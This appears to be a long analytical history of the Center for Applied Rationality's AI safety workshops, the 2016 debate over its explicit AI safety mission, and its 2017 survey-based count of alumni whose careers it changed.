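CFAR taught most of a standard workshop and added a day of discussion about AI alignment. Judging by the organiser's comparison with later workshops, 23 people attended, about half as many as proposed. One of them, Mark, said he had left confused.

CFAR had argued for the grant by saying that even very intelligent people have biases likely to distort their judgement of AI alignment. That may be true, but when CFAR tested its own participants for biases in its 2015 study, it found no sign of most of them. Bringing AI students together for a day to discuss alignment may have been useful whether or not it made them less biased.

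CFAR also held a Workshop on AI Safety Strategy, but much less information about it is public. Strategy here means broad questions about how to make the arrival of advanced AI go well, rather than technical research. MIRI (2017) mentioned in its March newsletter that it had attended a CFAR retreat on AI safety strategy, probably this workshop or one like it. If MIRI's staff were typical of the guests, the retreat may have done more to help people already in the field think together than to bring in new ones. It is unclear who else was invited, who paid and whether anyone found a job through it.

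### AI Risk for Computer Scientists

CFAR and MIRI held the first AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) workshop in February 2018 and seven more that year. Some CFAR staff had started the programme as a fairly independent project, but it became one of the two or three most important things CFAR did. MIRI paid the direct expenses and lent some of its researchers. A LessWrong reader later described CFAR as about 60% a hiring ground for MIRI, and Salamon seems to have agreed that this had been true for a few years.

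The AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) workshops had only about 15 participants, to leave time for one-on-one conversations. According to MIRI's page for the programme, participants would spend four days at the house in Bodega Bay, a former bed-and-breakfast. Attendance was free, and MIRI would cover flights from anywhere in the world, whereas someone attending a mainline workshop might pay the full fee.

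MIRI looked for participants mainly in communities whose style of thinking seemed suited to AI safety, such as functional programmers, who write programs as combinations of mathematical functions. The timetable mixed rationality classes with sessions on forecasting, possible research directions and where different people thought the technical problems lay. Over time the organisers devoted more of the programme to AI risk and the mistakes people make when discussing it.

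### A participant who was also a candidate

The most detailed account of AIRCS comes from Arthur, a former postdoctoral researcher in logic and automata theory, who applied for work at MIRI in 2019. Yudkowsky had shared a post by Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI recruiter, urging every effective altruist software engineer to apply if they could imagine working there. Arthur was neither quite an effective altruist nor a software engineer, but he liked MIRI's mathematics and thought he would let the staff decide whether he was suitable.

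Arthur first took an easy online programming quiz. He then had two one-hour calls with a MIRI researcher, one about his background and one technical. MIRI invited him to AIRCS and gave him a paid two-day programming task. Two hours of this work paid more than a French PhD student earns in a day. Arthur did not understand why MIRI had invited him before seeing his work. Shlegeris replied that he had thought Arthur was very likely to do well on the task, and that Arthur had done well.

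About a month later Arthur was in California with around 20 other participants. Sessions lasted 70 minutes, with long breaks, and staff taught small groups whose members kept changing. Participants learned double crux, Focusing and other CFAR techniques, and applied them to a problem of their own or one about AI.

They also did "circling", a group exercise in which, as Arthur understood it, people try to notice what they are feeling and put it into words. They did two small circles in the first two days and a long one with everybody on the third. Another participant asked why they were spending so much of a four-day workshop on AI this way. Arthur decided to trust the organisers and expected the point to become clear, but it never quite did.

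In one session on AI, Shlegeris compared the computing power of computers with that of brains and of evolution. By that comparison, today's supercomputers should be able to simulate a human, and future ones should be able to simulate the whole evolution of life. He then asked the group what was wrong with the argument. Arthur thought technology doesn't work that way, because programs fail by default until someone has a detailed plan and puts in the effort. But he gave a milder objection, partly because the full one was hard to explain and partly because he doubted it would help him get hired.

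AIRCS was supposed to help people reason well about AI risk, but MIRI was also using it to evaluate them as potential employees. These purposes conflicted, because anyone who wanted a job at MIRI had a reason to hide their doubts.

Arthur kept asking individual staff why they were so sure that dangerous AI was coming. One told him that human-level AI was fewer than ten breakthroughs away. Others pointed to the speed of progress, or to the possibility of copying a human brain in a computer. He talked this through with them just after the class on double crux, and found that much of the disagreement came from his greater pessimism about the future of research. He doubted that companies would fund decades of basic science, or that universities could. He thought the technique might have helped them find this source of disagreement, as CFAR designed it to do, though neither side changed its mind.

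He still left without understanding why the staff thought the risk was so high or what he could do about it. One staff member suggested reading an online forum on alignment and posting any ideas he had. Another told him his questions showed that he didn't understand the risks.

The exercises were awkward for him as well. His biggest problem was that he needed a job, and the people teaching him to solve his problems might help decide whether he got one. On the last day he had to fill in a feedback form about what was, for him, part of a job interview. On a trip to the beach he told the recruiter that all this was difficult. A MIRI employee had earlier told him to treat the workshop as a place to socialise and not as an interview. Half a week after the workshop ended, MIRI told him it did not want to go further with him for the time being.

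### The organisers' replies

Shlegeris confirmed that the workshop had made the difference. Before it, he had guessed that Arthur knew too little about AI safety to fit in at MIRI immediately, but he thought inviting him was worth the risk. He thought Arthur had misinterpreted several people and that he himself had been unusually open with candidates. He believed he had warned Arthur that the workshop might be awkward. Arthur said he might have forgotten this, but that it would have helped to know about the doubts over his background.

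His complaint about the workshop's purpose is partly a misunderstanding. Staff had told him that some participants might go on to other organisations, and that AI safety needed ideas from people in many fields. They also wanted a group they could contact if the field suddenly needed more researchers. Salamon repeated that AIRCS was only partly a recruiting programme for MIRI and that she hoped alumni would follow various careers in AI safety. But participants will reasonably wonder which purpose applies to them when one event is meant to introduce a subject, build a network and screen job candidates.

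Arthur also reported that Salamon had a rule against explaining AI risk to anyone who had not asked about it, because some people panic when they take it seriously. Salamon and Shlegeris both denied that it was a rule. Salamon said she was cautious about such conversations and tried to let people take in the subject at their own pace. She also said she tried to answer people's arguments without worrying about which way they would change their minds. In one class, she had participants list reasons why thinking about AI risk might be a bad idea.

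Arthur did not regret going and thought the staff had looked after people well. Mark, who wrote to reassure him, said he had felt similar confusion. After the organiser explained that Mark had attended CFAR for ML, not AIRCS, Mark said that many of Arthur's descriptions still matched his own memories. These are only two accounts, but they suggest that the lack of clarity was not due only to Arthur's job application.

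Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer whom Arthur had enjoyed talking to, was much more favourable. He had been to eight or ten AIRCS workshops, partly to learn how to discuss AI safety with the computer scientists and mathematicians he knew. He had also been working with MIRI for about 16 months, was glad of the freedom it gave him, and joked that its director had found an effective way to leash him to the cause. His comment shows how AIRCS could help someone already on good terms with MIRI and widen MIRI's contacts, but it is weaker evidence about newcomers.

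Another LessWrong user thought the process sounded healthy, because an employer and a candidate get to know each other far better over several days than in a short interview. He added that most participants seemed to enjoy such events and not to worry much about being assessed. But he had often felt the same pressure at rationalist and effective altruist gatherings, where a friendly conversation might affect someone's job prospects, and he did not know what to do about it.

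It is unclear how many people MIRI hired through AIRCS. After a workshop, its staff discussed the candidates, and some participants could go on to a more technical alumni workshop. The last workshops took place in early 2020, before the pandemic. MIRI then ended the research programmes it had been hiring for, so it no longer had the same reason to pay for AIRCS when gatherings became possible again.

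The change also affected applicants outside the workshops. A software engineer took the same kind of online test that March, and complained in *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here’s what happened next* that MIRI had promised to get in touch once it could hire again but never did. The engineer had hoped to become a researcher eventually, so a better follow-up might have mattered.

### SPARC and ESPR

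The Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) was for school students, who were years away from a job in AI safety. It began in August 2012 and later ran for about two weeks each summer. Organisers chose students with exceptional mathematical ability, many of them among the best American performers in national or international competitions. CFAR helped run it and handled its money.

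Some of SPARC's classes were mathematical and others resembled CFAR's. The main staff in 2016 included Salamon, Critch, who was also a research fellow at MIRI, and Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. Everyone but Salamon worked on SPARC unpaid, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality* grant page. Gifted teenagers could therefore spend two weeks with people who might later be their colleagues in AI safety.

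SPARC had aims beyond education. The proposal that won it an FLI grant in 2015 described a summer of classes on AI, reducing bias and choosing a career that does a lot of good, with "AI safety research as a primary consideration". Many classes would cover AI and related technical subjects, and two would focus on AI's effects on society. Open Philanthropy, which also funded SPARC, was especially interested in the chance that students would become more aware of effective altruism and AI risk. It liked the instructors and thought the students unusually talented, but acknowledged that the students' age made the programme's impact hard to assess.

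A student who was 16 in 2015 would typically have started university in 2017 and finished a first degree around 2021. By then a university friend, a lecturer or the news might have introduced her to AI risk. Someone with her mathematical talent would also have had many other chances to enter AI research. SPARC may still have influenced her, because she met these ideas before choosing a subject or a career. But its influence would be much harder to identify than in Garrabrant's case, where a decision followed within weeks.

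SPARC inspired a European version, EuroSPARC, held in Oxford in 2016 with slightly more CFAR-like content and a largely separate staff. It moved to London in 2017 as the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR). In 2019 CFAR handed it over to a new organisation under Jan Kulveit, one of the effective altruists who had helped CFAR hold its workshops in Prague.

### The fellowships that recruit now

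Longer fellowships now do much of this recruiting. MATS, a research programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in the summer of 2026, with partners including Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. MIRI has a new fellowship for research on AI governance. *Announcing* (yams, peterbarnett and colleagues, 2025) describes finding full-time staff as one of the fellowship's main goals, so applicants know from the start what MIRI is looking for. Fellows work for eight weeks, mostly remotely, and receive $1,200 a week, according to the *MIRI Technical Governance Research Fellowship* listing. *My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026) describes entering the field through the Cambridge ERA fellowship. Residential workshops also continue. *Are we cooked?* (2026) describes one that student groups at MIT and Harvard held for people who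 had already shown an interest through campus reading groups.

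## The 2016 dispute over an explicit AI safety mission

When CFAR held its workshop for machine learning students in September 2016, its stated purpose was still not tied to any particular problem. That changed on December 3, when Salamon (2016), in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, told LessWrong readers that CFAR cared "a lot about AI Safety efforts in particular" and would focus on the fairly small groups of people working on existential risk. She compared the change to Muehlhauser's reform of the Singularity Institute, which had replaced chaos with a simple structure that outsiders could understand.

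About a week later, CFAR put a new mission statement on its website. On December 12, Salamon published a second post, *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* (2016), because people had come to her with objections. Several of these people thought AI safety was incredibly important and wanted CFAR to stay cause-neutral for that reason.

### The argument for a narrower audience

Salamon did not set out her reasoning as a formal argument, but across the two posts it goes roughly like this:

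1. If people ever build general AI, it will be an enormously big deal. Here she broadly followed Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.
2. Making it safe is a research problem that nobody has solved, so nobody has a set of opinions that others could simply copy.
3. Progress therefore depends more on how well people reason, alone and together, than on how many of them support AI safety.
4. CFAR can teach people to reason better.
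5. CFAR is too small to teach everyone, or to give every use of rationality equal attention.
6. It should therefore train people who would do more for AI safety if they reasoned better, and who are able to train with CFAR.

The third step does not quite follow from the second. An unsolved research problem may need more researchers as well as clearer thinking, and Soares believed that a lack of talented people had held MIRI back since 2013. The two views are compatible if MIRI was short of people who could think well about AI, not of sympathisers. But then CFAR could help by finding such people as well as by training them, and many of the case studies it published the following month are about people it helped find or choose a job.

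The fourth step is the weakest, and Salamon largely took it for granted. CFAR's own survey had found that participants became better organised and more motivated, but it provided little evidence about their reasoning.

She named three audiences. The first was students, researchers and project managers in AI and machine learning who cared about the problem and wanted to think better. The second was students and others around effective altruism who were looking for a career that did a lot of good. The third was "rationality geeks" who seriously wanted to work out how to think well about a subject as confusing as AI safety. She asked her readers whether they would rather reason badly themselves or be killed by a scientist or policy-maker who reasoned badly. The question is a little unfair, but it explains why she chose these audiences, since it makes sense to start by training the few people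 whose mistakes could harm everyone.

One reader doubted that people able to affect AI safety needed the training, arguing that they must know a lot about AI and that learning that much already takes a fair amount of rationality. Another reader answered with a story Daniel Kahneman tells about himself. Kahneman, who helped discover the planning fallacy, once assembled a team to write a school textbook on judgement. The members' estimates of how long the draft would take centred on two years. Then the team's curriculum expert recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished, and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

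The story does show that experts, even experts on bias, may not apply what they know to their own decisions. A third reader concluded that if Kahneman could not escape the planning fallacy, teachers of rationality might not improve anyone's reasoning. That goes too far, since knowing about a bias could reduce it without eliminating it, but the objection is still a problem for the fourth step.

The mission statement described the same choice in more general terms. CFAR would give high-quality training to a small number of people it thought "in an unusually good position to help the world". In the discussion of *CFAR’s new mission statement (on our website)*, a reader asked for evidence that these people were better placed than other equally intelligent people in rich countries. Others complained about jargon such as "original seeing" and "inside view", and one thought the document read more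 like Salamon's thoughts on CFAR's identity than a mission statement.

### What would stay the same

A commenter called orthonormal hoped someone else would take over teaching the general educated public if CFAR was giving it up. Salamon replied that CFAR would keep running its ordinary workshops, at least for now, with less direct focus on them but about as much development work. She said that an independent rationality community, with different people doing different things, improved the art of rationality and kept it honest, and that CFAR still needed the workshop fees for part of its budget. Participants who came for help with their own lives would therefore be helping to pay for an organisation with an AI safety mission.

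Readers were unsure how far the change went. After talking to visitors at an open house, Salamon added a note to her first post. The note began "Even though our aim is explicitly AI Safety", and in it she promised that CFAR would still run some exploratory workshops that were not derived from AI safety, because play helps to produce a full art of rationality. One reader objected that the original post had never called AI safety a new focus. Salamon agreed that the framing mattered and deleted the note. The reader then pointed out that some people would still take the title to mean "CFAR's new focus: AI Safety", and someone else said they had read it that way until then.

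On December 16, Stephanie Zolayvar, the former Google engineer who had joined Arbital, tried to summarize the change in one sentence for discussion. Zolayvar (2016) wrote in *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission* that CFAR had revised its mission to focus partly on AI safety. Salamon replied that she wanted a "wrong question button". Her own formula for CFAR's purpose was "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk". She thought this meant something totally different from Zolayvar's description, but admitted that she had not yet worked out how to say it clearly.

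The formula is less contradictory than it sounds. A government may pay for pure mathematics because some of it will turn out to be useful, and still get better mathematics by letting mathematicians follow their curiosity. Similarly, CFAR might develop better methods for thinking about AI if its staff did not keep asking whether each method was good for AI safety. This policy works reasonably well for research but helps less with admissions, where a free place has to go either to a machine learning student or to somebody else.

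### "Brier-boosting, not Signal-boosting"

Salamon admitted that CFAR's staff were tempted to get everyone to drop their own ideas about AI safety and adopt the staff's, which she called "signal boosting". She said CFAR forced itself not to do this. Instead, it would spread general thinking skills and let people reach their own conclusions, an approach she called "Brier boosting".

A Brier score measures how accurate someone's predictions are. For one prediction it is

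(probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who gives a 50% chance to an event that then happens scores 0.25, and someone who gives it 40% scores 0.36.

A commenter called JonahSinick pointed out that a lower Brier score is better, so nobody should want to boost it. A more serious problem was how the score treats small probabilities. Suppose one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it one in a million, and it happens. Their scores differ by only about 0.02, although the second person was far more wrong. A logarithmic score, which JonahSinick preferred, would make the second person's penalty three times the first's. Salamon explained that the name was just a pun on "signal boosting" and that she had not meant to recommend the Brier score in particular.

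People disagree about whether the probability of an AI catastrophe is 1% or one in a million, and the outcome will not be known in time to score their estimates. CFAR could test participants on other predictions, but when it tested their calibration in 2014 and 2015, it detected no bias to correct.

The distinction does give a way to judge CFAR's behaviour. If staff wanted to raise accuracy rather than spread a message, they should have been as pleased with a participant who examined the arguments carefully and decided that AI risk was overblown as with one who came to agree with them. CFAR may have had such alumni, but its case studies left them out by design.

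### Would the mission distort the teaching?

In the discussion of *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety*, a lawyer who worked on homelessness and had attended one of the first minicamps in 2011 made the fullest case against the change. The lawyer argued that the methods of rationality were young and that cause neutrality protected them. If CFAR officially held that AI risk came first, and its staff worked with AI people and socialised with rationalists who mostly agreed, they would be strongly tempted to discover and teach only methods that supported that conclusion. Even perfectly honest staff would learn only from one sort of person.

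The lawyer also worried that nobody would notice if CFAR went wrong. People working on climate change can check the temperature, and people working on nuclear proliferation can count the warheads they have secured, but only technical experts can judge progress on AI risk. If CFAR trained those experts, few of them might be willing to say it had failed.

Another reader answered that there had been visible progress, citing Elon Musk's $10 million gift for AI safety after the Future of Life Institute's conference. The gift shows that AI safety attracted money and attention, but not whether AI became safer or whether CFAR's methods were sound.

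The lawyer had no objection to seminars for AI researchers, but opposed raising their share of CFAR's effort from perhaps half to all of it. In the lawyer's view, running four such seminars a quarter instead of two would not make up for losing contact with people who think differently. A defender of the change replied that the main benefit was coordination rather than extra seminars. If everyone in a group knows that the others are committed to AI safety, and knows that the others know it, they can make plans that depend on one another. An organisation that still presented itself as roughly neutral would not give them that assurance. This is an advantage for people who have already made up their minds, but a group whose members all share that commitment is also the kind of bubble the lawyer feared.

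Salamon's second post contains the nearest thing to an answer. She listed what CFAR would keep from cause neutrality:

- It would give participants all the information they would want from their own point of view, even where staff thought some of it misleading or likely to lead to the "wrong" conclusion.
- It would introduce them to skilled thinkers they would want to talk to, whatever those thinkers believed.
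- It would treat them as they themselves would wish, and do nothing that would work less well if they knew how it worked.

The last promise rules out, for instance, a workshop that presents itself as help with procrastination while quietly steering people toward MIRI. To illustrate the first promise, one reader imagined a libertarian asking a social democrat about government policy. The social democrat could mention only the evidence for her own side, or she could tell him everything relevant that she knew. CFAR's side confirmed that it would seriously try to do the equivalent of the second.

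These promises cover how staff treat participants, so they would stop CFAR from hiding arguments. They do much less to address the lawyer's concern, which was about which methods staff would think of. Staff who only met people like themselves might never discover some techniques. The exploratory workshops and the continued mainline ones were a better safeguard, as long as they kept attracting a mix of people.

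Salamon addressed pressure on the staff in a footnote explaining that "we believe" meant CFAR would act as though something were true, not that each employee had to believe it. An instructor who doubted the case for AI risk could therefore stay, but would have to act on it at work.

### Pressure on participants, and a smaller pool

One reader thought AI safety was important and was glad that CFAR would pay attention to it, but also worried about making it an explicit aim. Participants would feel more pressure to accept the community's view that AI safety mattered and would be less likely to think it through. This would be a serious problem on Salamon's own terms, because her argument rested on good reasoning being scarce.

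Her promises about information only partly answer this objection, because they don't remove the pressure that can arise when jobs and friendships might depend on agreeing. Arthur softened an objection at his AIRCS workshop because of such pressure.

Being open about the mission helps in a different way, because participants who know what the staff hope for can take that into account. But it also keeps some sceptics away. In the discussion under *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, someone who had really enjoyed that year's May workshop said they had been willing to attend partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, "or at least pretends to be separate". They were very sceptical of much of MIRI's work on AI and did not want their friends to associate them with it. If people like this don't attend, the participants who do will hear fewer doubts from one another.

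The same point troubled people who wanted CFAR to recruit. One reader summed up the old route as "Come for the rationality, stay for the x-risk", and expected the change to make newcomers harder to attract. Another thought this was fine as long as those who did come were more relevant to AI safety.

Suppose a neutral workshop attracts 100 people, and 4 of them enter AI safety who would not have done so otherwise. If an openly AI-focused workshop attracts 40 people, 10% of them must enter the field because of the workshop for it to do as well. A larger share of its attendees would probably enter AI safety, but many people who choose such a workshop are already on their way into the field, so fewer of them would enter because of CFAR. Salamon replied that CFAR could not pursue every opportunity without spreading itself too thin, but this does not settle which workshop would produce more new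 researchers.

### One organisation or two

To avoid the problem, the reader who worried about pressure suggested that CFAR keep teaching rationality in general and that someone start a new organisation to improve reasoning about AI, much as Open Philanthropy had split off from GiveWell without replacing GiveWell's work.

Salamon found the idea interesting but guessed that there was not enough money or staff to run a good standalone rationality organisation in CFAR's place. She also said that CFAR still had an interest in the rationality community and should support it. The reader guessed that there was enough money, and thought that if there were two organisations, the general one should keep the CFAR name because it would benefit more from it. The reader also argued that even if resources were tight in 2016, they probably would not be for long, and that a split would become more expensive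 over time.

Neither gave figures. Salamon knew the accounts and the staff, so her guess probably deserves more weight for that winter. But it does not address the reader's main point, that outsiders would suspect a hidden purpose behind any general workshop run by an AI safety organisation, however sincerely the staff taught it.

Someone else proposed a thought experiment in which two CFARs, one devoted to rationality in general and the other to AI safety, start with identical teams and share nothing. After two years, each writes a curriculum for the other. If the general team wrote the better curriculum for AI safety, the new focus would have slowed CFAR's research even when judged by its value to AI safety. Nobody could run this experiment, but it addresses the central question of the dispute, whether a narrow aim would improve the methods or stunt them.

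Some donors had already decided whether to keep giving. The lawyer expected to stop making modest annual gifts. Another donor had stopped giving, having held back for years because CFAR seemed biased in the causes it favoured, and offered to give more than before to any cause-neutral institute that someone founded. At least one reader liked the change and planned to keep giving. CFAR offered to discuss the likely effects of a donation with anyone, and recommended both itself and MIRI as very good places to give that year. This could hardly satisfy people who wanted to fund a neutral organisation, but they had understood the announcement correctly, and one merit of making it was that they could now choose to give elsewhere.

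### Smith, Galef and Convergence

Two of CFAR's founders, Valentine Smith and Julia Galef, had also wanted a cause-neutral rationality organisation and had joined in 2012 intending to create one. In a footnote to the second post, Salamon wrote that she had "goofed this up historically in several instances", most notably with Smith and Galef. She thought most failures of this kind came from poor planning rather than deviousness, and compared them to telling a friend that a project will be finished by Tuesday and then not finishing it. She expected that a simpler and clearer mission would make it easier for her to do better.

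The admission was frank, but the comparison makes the mistake sound smaller than it was. The friend finds out on Tuesday, whereas Smith and Galef had put more than four years into CFAR before it publicly adopted a purpose different from the one they had joined for. But Salamon had announced in 2011 that the first camp was meant to reduce existential risk, so they had some chance to learn what she hoped for. She seems to have let them believe that her own interests would not govern CFAR, more than she misled them about what those interests were.

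Galef stepped down as president at the end of 2016. The *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* dates what may be the first mention of her next project to December 10, when Salamon told a LessWrong reader that Galef would launch a small spin-off called Convergence. It would arrange double crux conversations between effective altruists and people close to the movement in technology companies and universities. Convergence would remain under CFAR's auspices for the time being, but Salamon said it "will not have opinions on AI". The spin-off later became the Update Project.

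The new mission may well have contributed to Galef's departure, given the timing and the promise of neutrality on AI, but Salamon did not say so, and starting her own project would have been reason enough to leave. Salamon mentioned Convergence in answer to the proposal for two organisations, and was not sure that it was what the reader wanted. The reader welcomed it but thought its remit too specialised to replace general training. Convergence could not have helped someone with a thesis or a habit.

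### A new purpose or an old one

One commenter asked whether CFAR was admitting that it could not help people with anything except AI safety. Another suspected that AI had been CFAR's "endgame all along", and that CFAR was saying so now because it had built a base of people who liked it.

There is a lot of evidence that the purpose predated the announcement, which would mean that CFAR had only made an existing plan more specific. Salamon was unsure how much had changed, and promised to discuss "the extent to which it is in fact a change". She wrote that CFAR had already been focusing on the three audiences, and had worked backwards partly from AI safety since before it became fashionable. According to CFAR's biography of her, she left graduate school in philosophy in 2008 to work on AI risk and on building the rationality community. CFAR had run a summer programme for MIRI in 2015, and in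 July 2016 Open Philanthropy had agreed to fund workshops meant to lead some participants into new careers. One person who defended the announcement also remembered CFAR explaining at a 2014 effective altruism conference that it looked for a mix of rationality, altruism and competence, and hoped that participants would pick up these qualities from one another.

But the explicit AI safety mission was a change for people at CFAR other than Salamon. Two of the four founders had joined to build something else. In its 2013 fundraising post, CFAR had promised to help people solve important problems, whatever those turned out to be, and participants had paid thousands of dollars on that understanding. The May participant's comment shows that some would have chosen differently if they had known.

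It seems that the founders wanted different things and that a neutral mission let them work together without resolving their disagreement. This is more likely than the secret plan implied by talk of an endgame, since CFAR's first camp had existential risk in its title. By late 2016 the AI programmes were growing, and Salamon decided to settle the disagreement. CFAR's stated mission therefore changed more than its work. At least one of the people running the earlier workshops had hoped from the beginning that they would lead people into AI safety, so the careers that followed were not simply a lucky by-product of teaching people to think.

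CFAR still did more than recruit after the announcement. In *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* (2019), its staff suggested that readers ask why they did so much recruitment and education for AI alignment research yet "wouldn’t be happy doing only that", and whether CFAR should change its name to something less general. CFAR kept the name, but when it announced its revived workshops in *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*, it asked people to call it "A Center for Applied Rationality" because it no longer wanted to look like the one central place for the subject.

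## Counting the careers that CFAR changed

By June 2017 CFAR had 894 alumni and had published case studies of thirteen of them. It now tried to count everyone whose career or giving it had changed for the better. CFAR's staff had told Open Philanthropy in *Metrics and Milestones* that they would devise and publish measures of their work, including one based on changes in participants' plans.

CFAR published the results as its 2017 Impact Report. The staff counted 159 alumni, most of whom seem not to have been working on AI safety. They also interviewed some of the most successful. All the interviewees who worked on AI safety had known about the subject before attending.

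### How CFAR decided whom to count

CFAR sent a survey to all its alumni in May 2016, and an updated version with more room for written answers in June 2017. It asked whether they thought their positive impact on the world had increased because of their contact with CFAR. If so, it asked what they were doing differently and how CFAR had affected the change. Staff then read the answers and decided whether each person met three criteria:

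- Their current path was high-impact.
- It was substantially better than their old path.
- CFAR had played a significant role in the change.

CFAR recorded an "increase in expected impact", or IEI, for anyone who met all three. In a newsletter to alumni, CFAR (2017) said that Dan Keys, who had run the 2015 study, had done "his heroic best" to work out what difference CFAR had made.

People whose contribution was money had to have given $5,000 to effective charities or plan to give 5% of their income. For example, an engineer might have given $2,000 before her workshop and $9,000 since. Both the $9,000 and the $7,000 increase exceed $5,000. But if she would have given $6,000 anyway, CFAR is responsible for only $3,000, so she does not count.

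Careers had no such threshold. A path could qualify because of what the person might do later, as long as they were taking concrete steps. Our imaginary student would have counted if she had used her leave to try AI safety research and CFAR's staff believed the workshop had played a large part in that. The total would still have included her if she had gone back to her thesis a month after answering the survey.

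CFAR's staff made all these judgements, and CFAR does not mention asking outsiders to check a sample. The staff also added a few people after conversations confirmed that they met the criteria.

### What the 159 were doing

CFAR sorted the 159 by each person's main type of work.

| Main type of work | People | Share of the 159 |
|---|---|---|
| Donating to effective altruist organisations or causes | 32 | 20% |
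| Taking concrete steps toward a technical AI safety career, but with no job or relevant work yet | 28 | 18% |
| Doing or preparing for other effective altruist work, mainly outside the movement's organisations | 27 | 17% |
| Working with other effective altruist or AI organisations, such as GiveWell, 80,000 Hours, DeepMind or OpenAI | 19 | 12% |
| Leading or helping to run effective altruist, rationality or AI groups and events | 17 | 11% |
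| Working at or collaborating with MIRI | 15 | 9% |
| Working with CFAR, SPARC or ESPR | 13 | 8% |
| Other | 8 | 5% |

The 159 were 18% of all alumni. But only about 450 people had answered the survey, and CFAR counted everyone else as unaffected unless it knew otherwise. If non-respondents resembled respondents, the true figure would be about 35%. CFAR also put about a quarter of respondents, some 110 people, in the "no IEI" group because they had written too little for the staff to judge. Excluding them as well would raise the figure to about 47%.

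So CFAR knew too little about some 550 of its 894 alumni to say whether it had changed their plans. But 35% is probably too high, because people who had stayed close to CFAR were more likely to have an IEI and presumably more likely to answer its survey. By CFAR's own standards, the real share was probably between 18% and 35%.

The total includes 13 people who went on to work with CFAR or its summer programmes. CFAR could count them as successes only by assuming that its own work was valuable, which was part of what it wanted to find out. Without them, the total falls to 146, or 16% of alumni.

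Two categories clearly belong to AI safety: MIRI, with 15 people, and the technical career path, with 28. Together they make up 43 of the 159, or 27%. Adding all 19 people at other effective altruist or AI organisations gives 62, or 39%. This is an upper bound for these three categories, since the 19 include people at places like GiveWell. The other categories may include a few more people connected with AI, since someone working on AI policy would belong with the 27 doing other effective altruist work, and some donors may have given to MIRI.

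Even so, more of the 159 had gone into other parts of effective altruism than into AI safety, and the largest single category was donors, so a simple count does not support the claim that the workshops mainly led people into AI safety. The 43 people CFAR could identify as having moved toward AI safety with its help were about 5% of all alumni, or one or two per workshop at an average of about 26 participants. Most of the 43 did not yet have a job in the field.

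AI safety might still account for most of the value. CFAR's staff rated the size of each IEI from 0.1 to 10, a scale that 80,000 Hours also used. People at MIRI and at the effective altruist and AI organisations had the highest average ratings, and donors and those in the "other" category had the lowest. CFAR did not give the averages. If the 43 people in AI safety had averaged three times as much as the other 116, they would make up 53% of the total:

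(43 × 3) ÷ (43 × 3 + 116 × 1) = 129 ÷ 245 = 53%

The staff had little faith in such sums. They thought one person's impact could be more than a hundred times another's, as when one founds and runs a charity and the other gives it $5,000. Without the cap of 10, they could not have said whether the founder deserved a 10, an 80 or a 200. If the other 158 people averaged 1, a single score of 200 would exceed their combined total.

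### Who was most likely to be counted

CFAR found three characteristics that strongly predicted an IEI. The clearest was continued involvement. Among alumni with an IEI, 35% had volunteered for CFAR or attended an alumni workshop since April 2015, compared with 7% of other respondents. About 450 people answered the survey, so roughly 76 had stayed involved, and roughly 56 of those, or nearly three-quarters, had an IEI. A little over a quarter of the remaining respondents had one.

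Of the people with an IEI, 29% said they had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area because of CFAR, compared with 7% of those without one.

Of the people whom CFAR had noted as involved in effective altruism or the rationalist community before they attended, 32% had an IEI, compared with 14% of those who had not been involved. Both figures are below the 35% for survey respondents as a whole, so CFAR must have calculated them from all its alumni. In that case, the overall rate of 18% implies that about a fifth of alumni had been involved beforehand, and that they account for around 60 of the 159 IEIs. The other 100 or so were among people whom CFAR had not noted as involved, though some of them may have been involved without CFAR knowing. Still, the workshops seem to have changed the plans of many newcomers, even though newcomers were less likely to change their plans than people already involved.

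None of this shows that volunteering or moving to California causes anyone to have more impact. CFAR pointed out that being especially excited about rationality and effective altruism might lead people to attend more events, move to the Bay Area and do important work. Some people may also have moved because their plans changed, since a job at MIRI requires living near Berkeley.

How CFAR coded the answers could also have strengthened the link. Staff needed enough information to award an IEI, and they had far more about a regular volunteer than about someone who had attended once in 2013 and written two lines in the survey.

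### Were the AI programmes more effective?

CFAR used its ratings to compare its mainline workshops with the programmes it had designed for AI safety (the summer fellowships, the strategy workshop and the 2016 workshop for machine learning researchers). It estimated that the AI programmes increased impact per participant about 3.3 times as much as the mainline workshops did.

Many people had attended more than one programme, and CFAR could not easily tell which had helped them most, so it did the calculation in two ways. One gave full credit to every programme a person attended, and the other credited only the first. If our student attended a mainline workshop one year and MSFP the next, and the staff rated her IEI at 6, the first method would count 6 for each programme. The second would count 6 for the mainline workshop and nothing for MSFP.

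The AI programmes came out ahead by a factor of 3.7 when CFAR gave full credit to every programme a person attended, and by 2.9 when it credited only the first. CFAR used the average. The two results are close enough to suggest that the ratio does not depend much on how CFAR handled repeat visitors.

The effect per participant depends on who attended. Staff chose people for the AI programmes for their technical ability and interest in AI safety. Scott Garrabrant was already making progress on MIRI's research problems when he arrived at MSFP, and he might have got a high rating after a mainline workshop as well. A fair comparison would need similar people in both kinds of programme. The summer fellowships were also free and several times longer than a mainline workshop, so a bigger effect per participant does not necessarily mean a bigger effect per day of teaching or per dollar.

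The estimate is also easy to misread as showing that ordinary workshops contributed little. Only about one in nine of CFAR's programmes had focused on AI safety. If all nine were the same size and the other eight did as well as a mainline workshop, the AI programme's share of the total would be:

3.3 ÷ (3.3 + 8) = 29%

The ordinary programmes would then account for the other 71%, simply because there were so many of them.

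### The alumni CFAR interviewed

In July 2017 CFAR asked 29 of its highest-impact alumni for 20-minute interviews. It focused on people whose work was relevant to existential risk and whom CFAR had plausibly helped, and it left out those whose impact came mainly from working at CFAR. Two did not reply or did not want a profile. CFAR dropped five more because it seemed to have had little effect on their paths, and it profiled the other 22.

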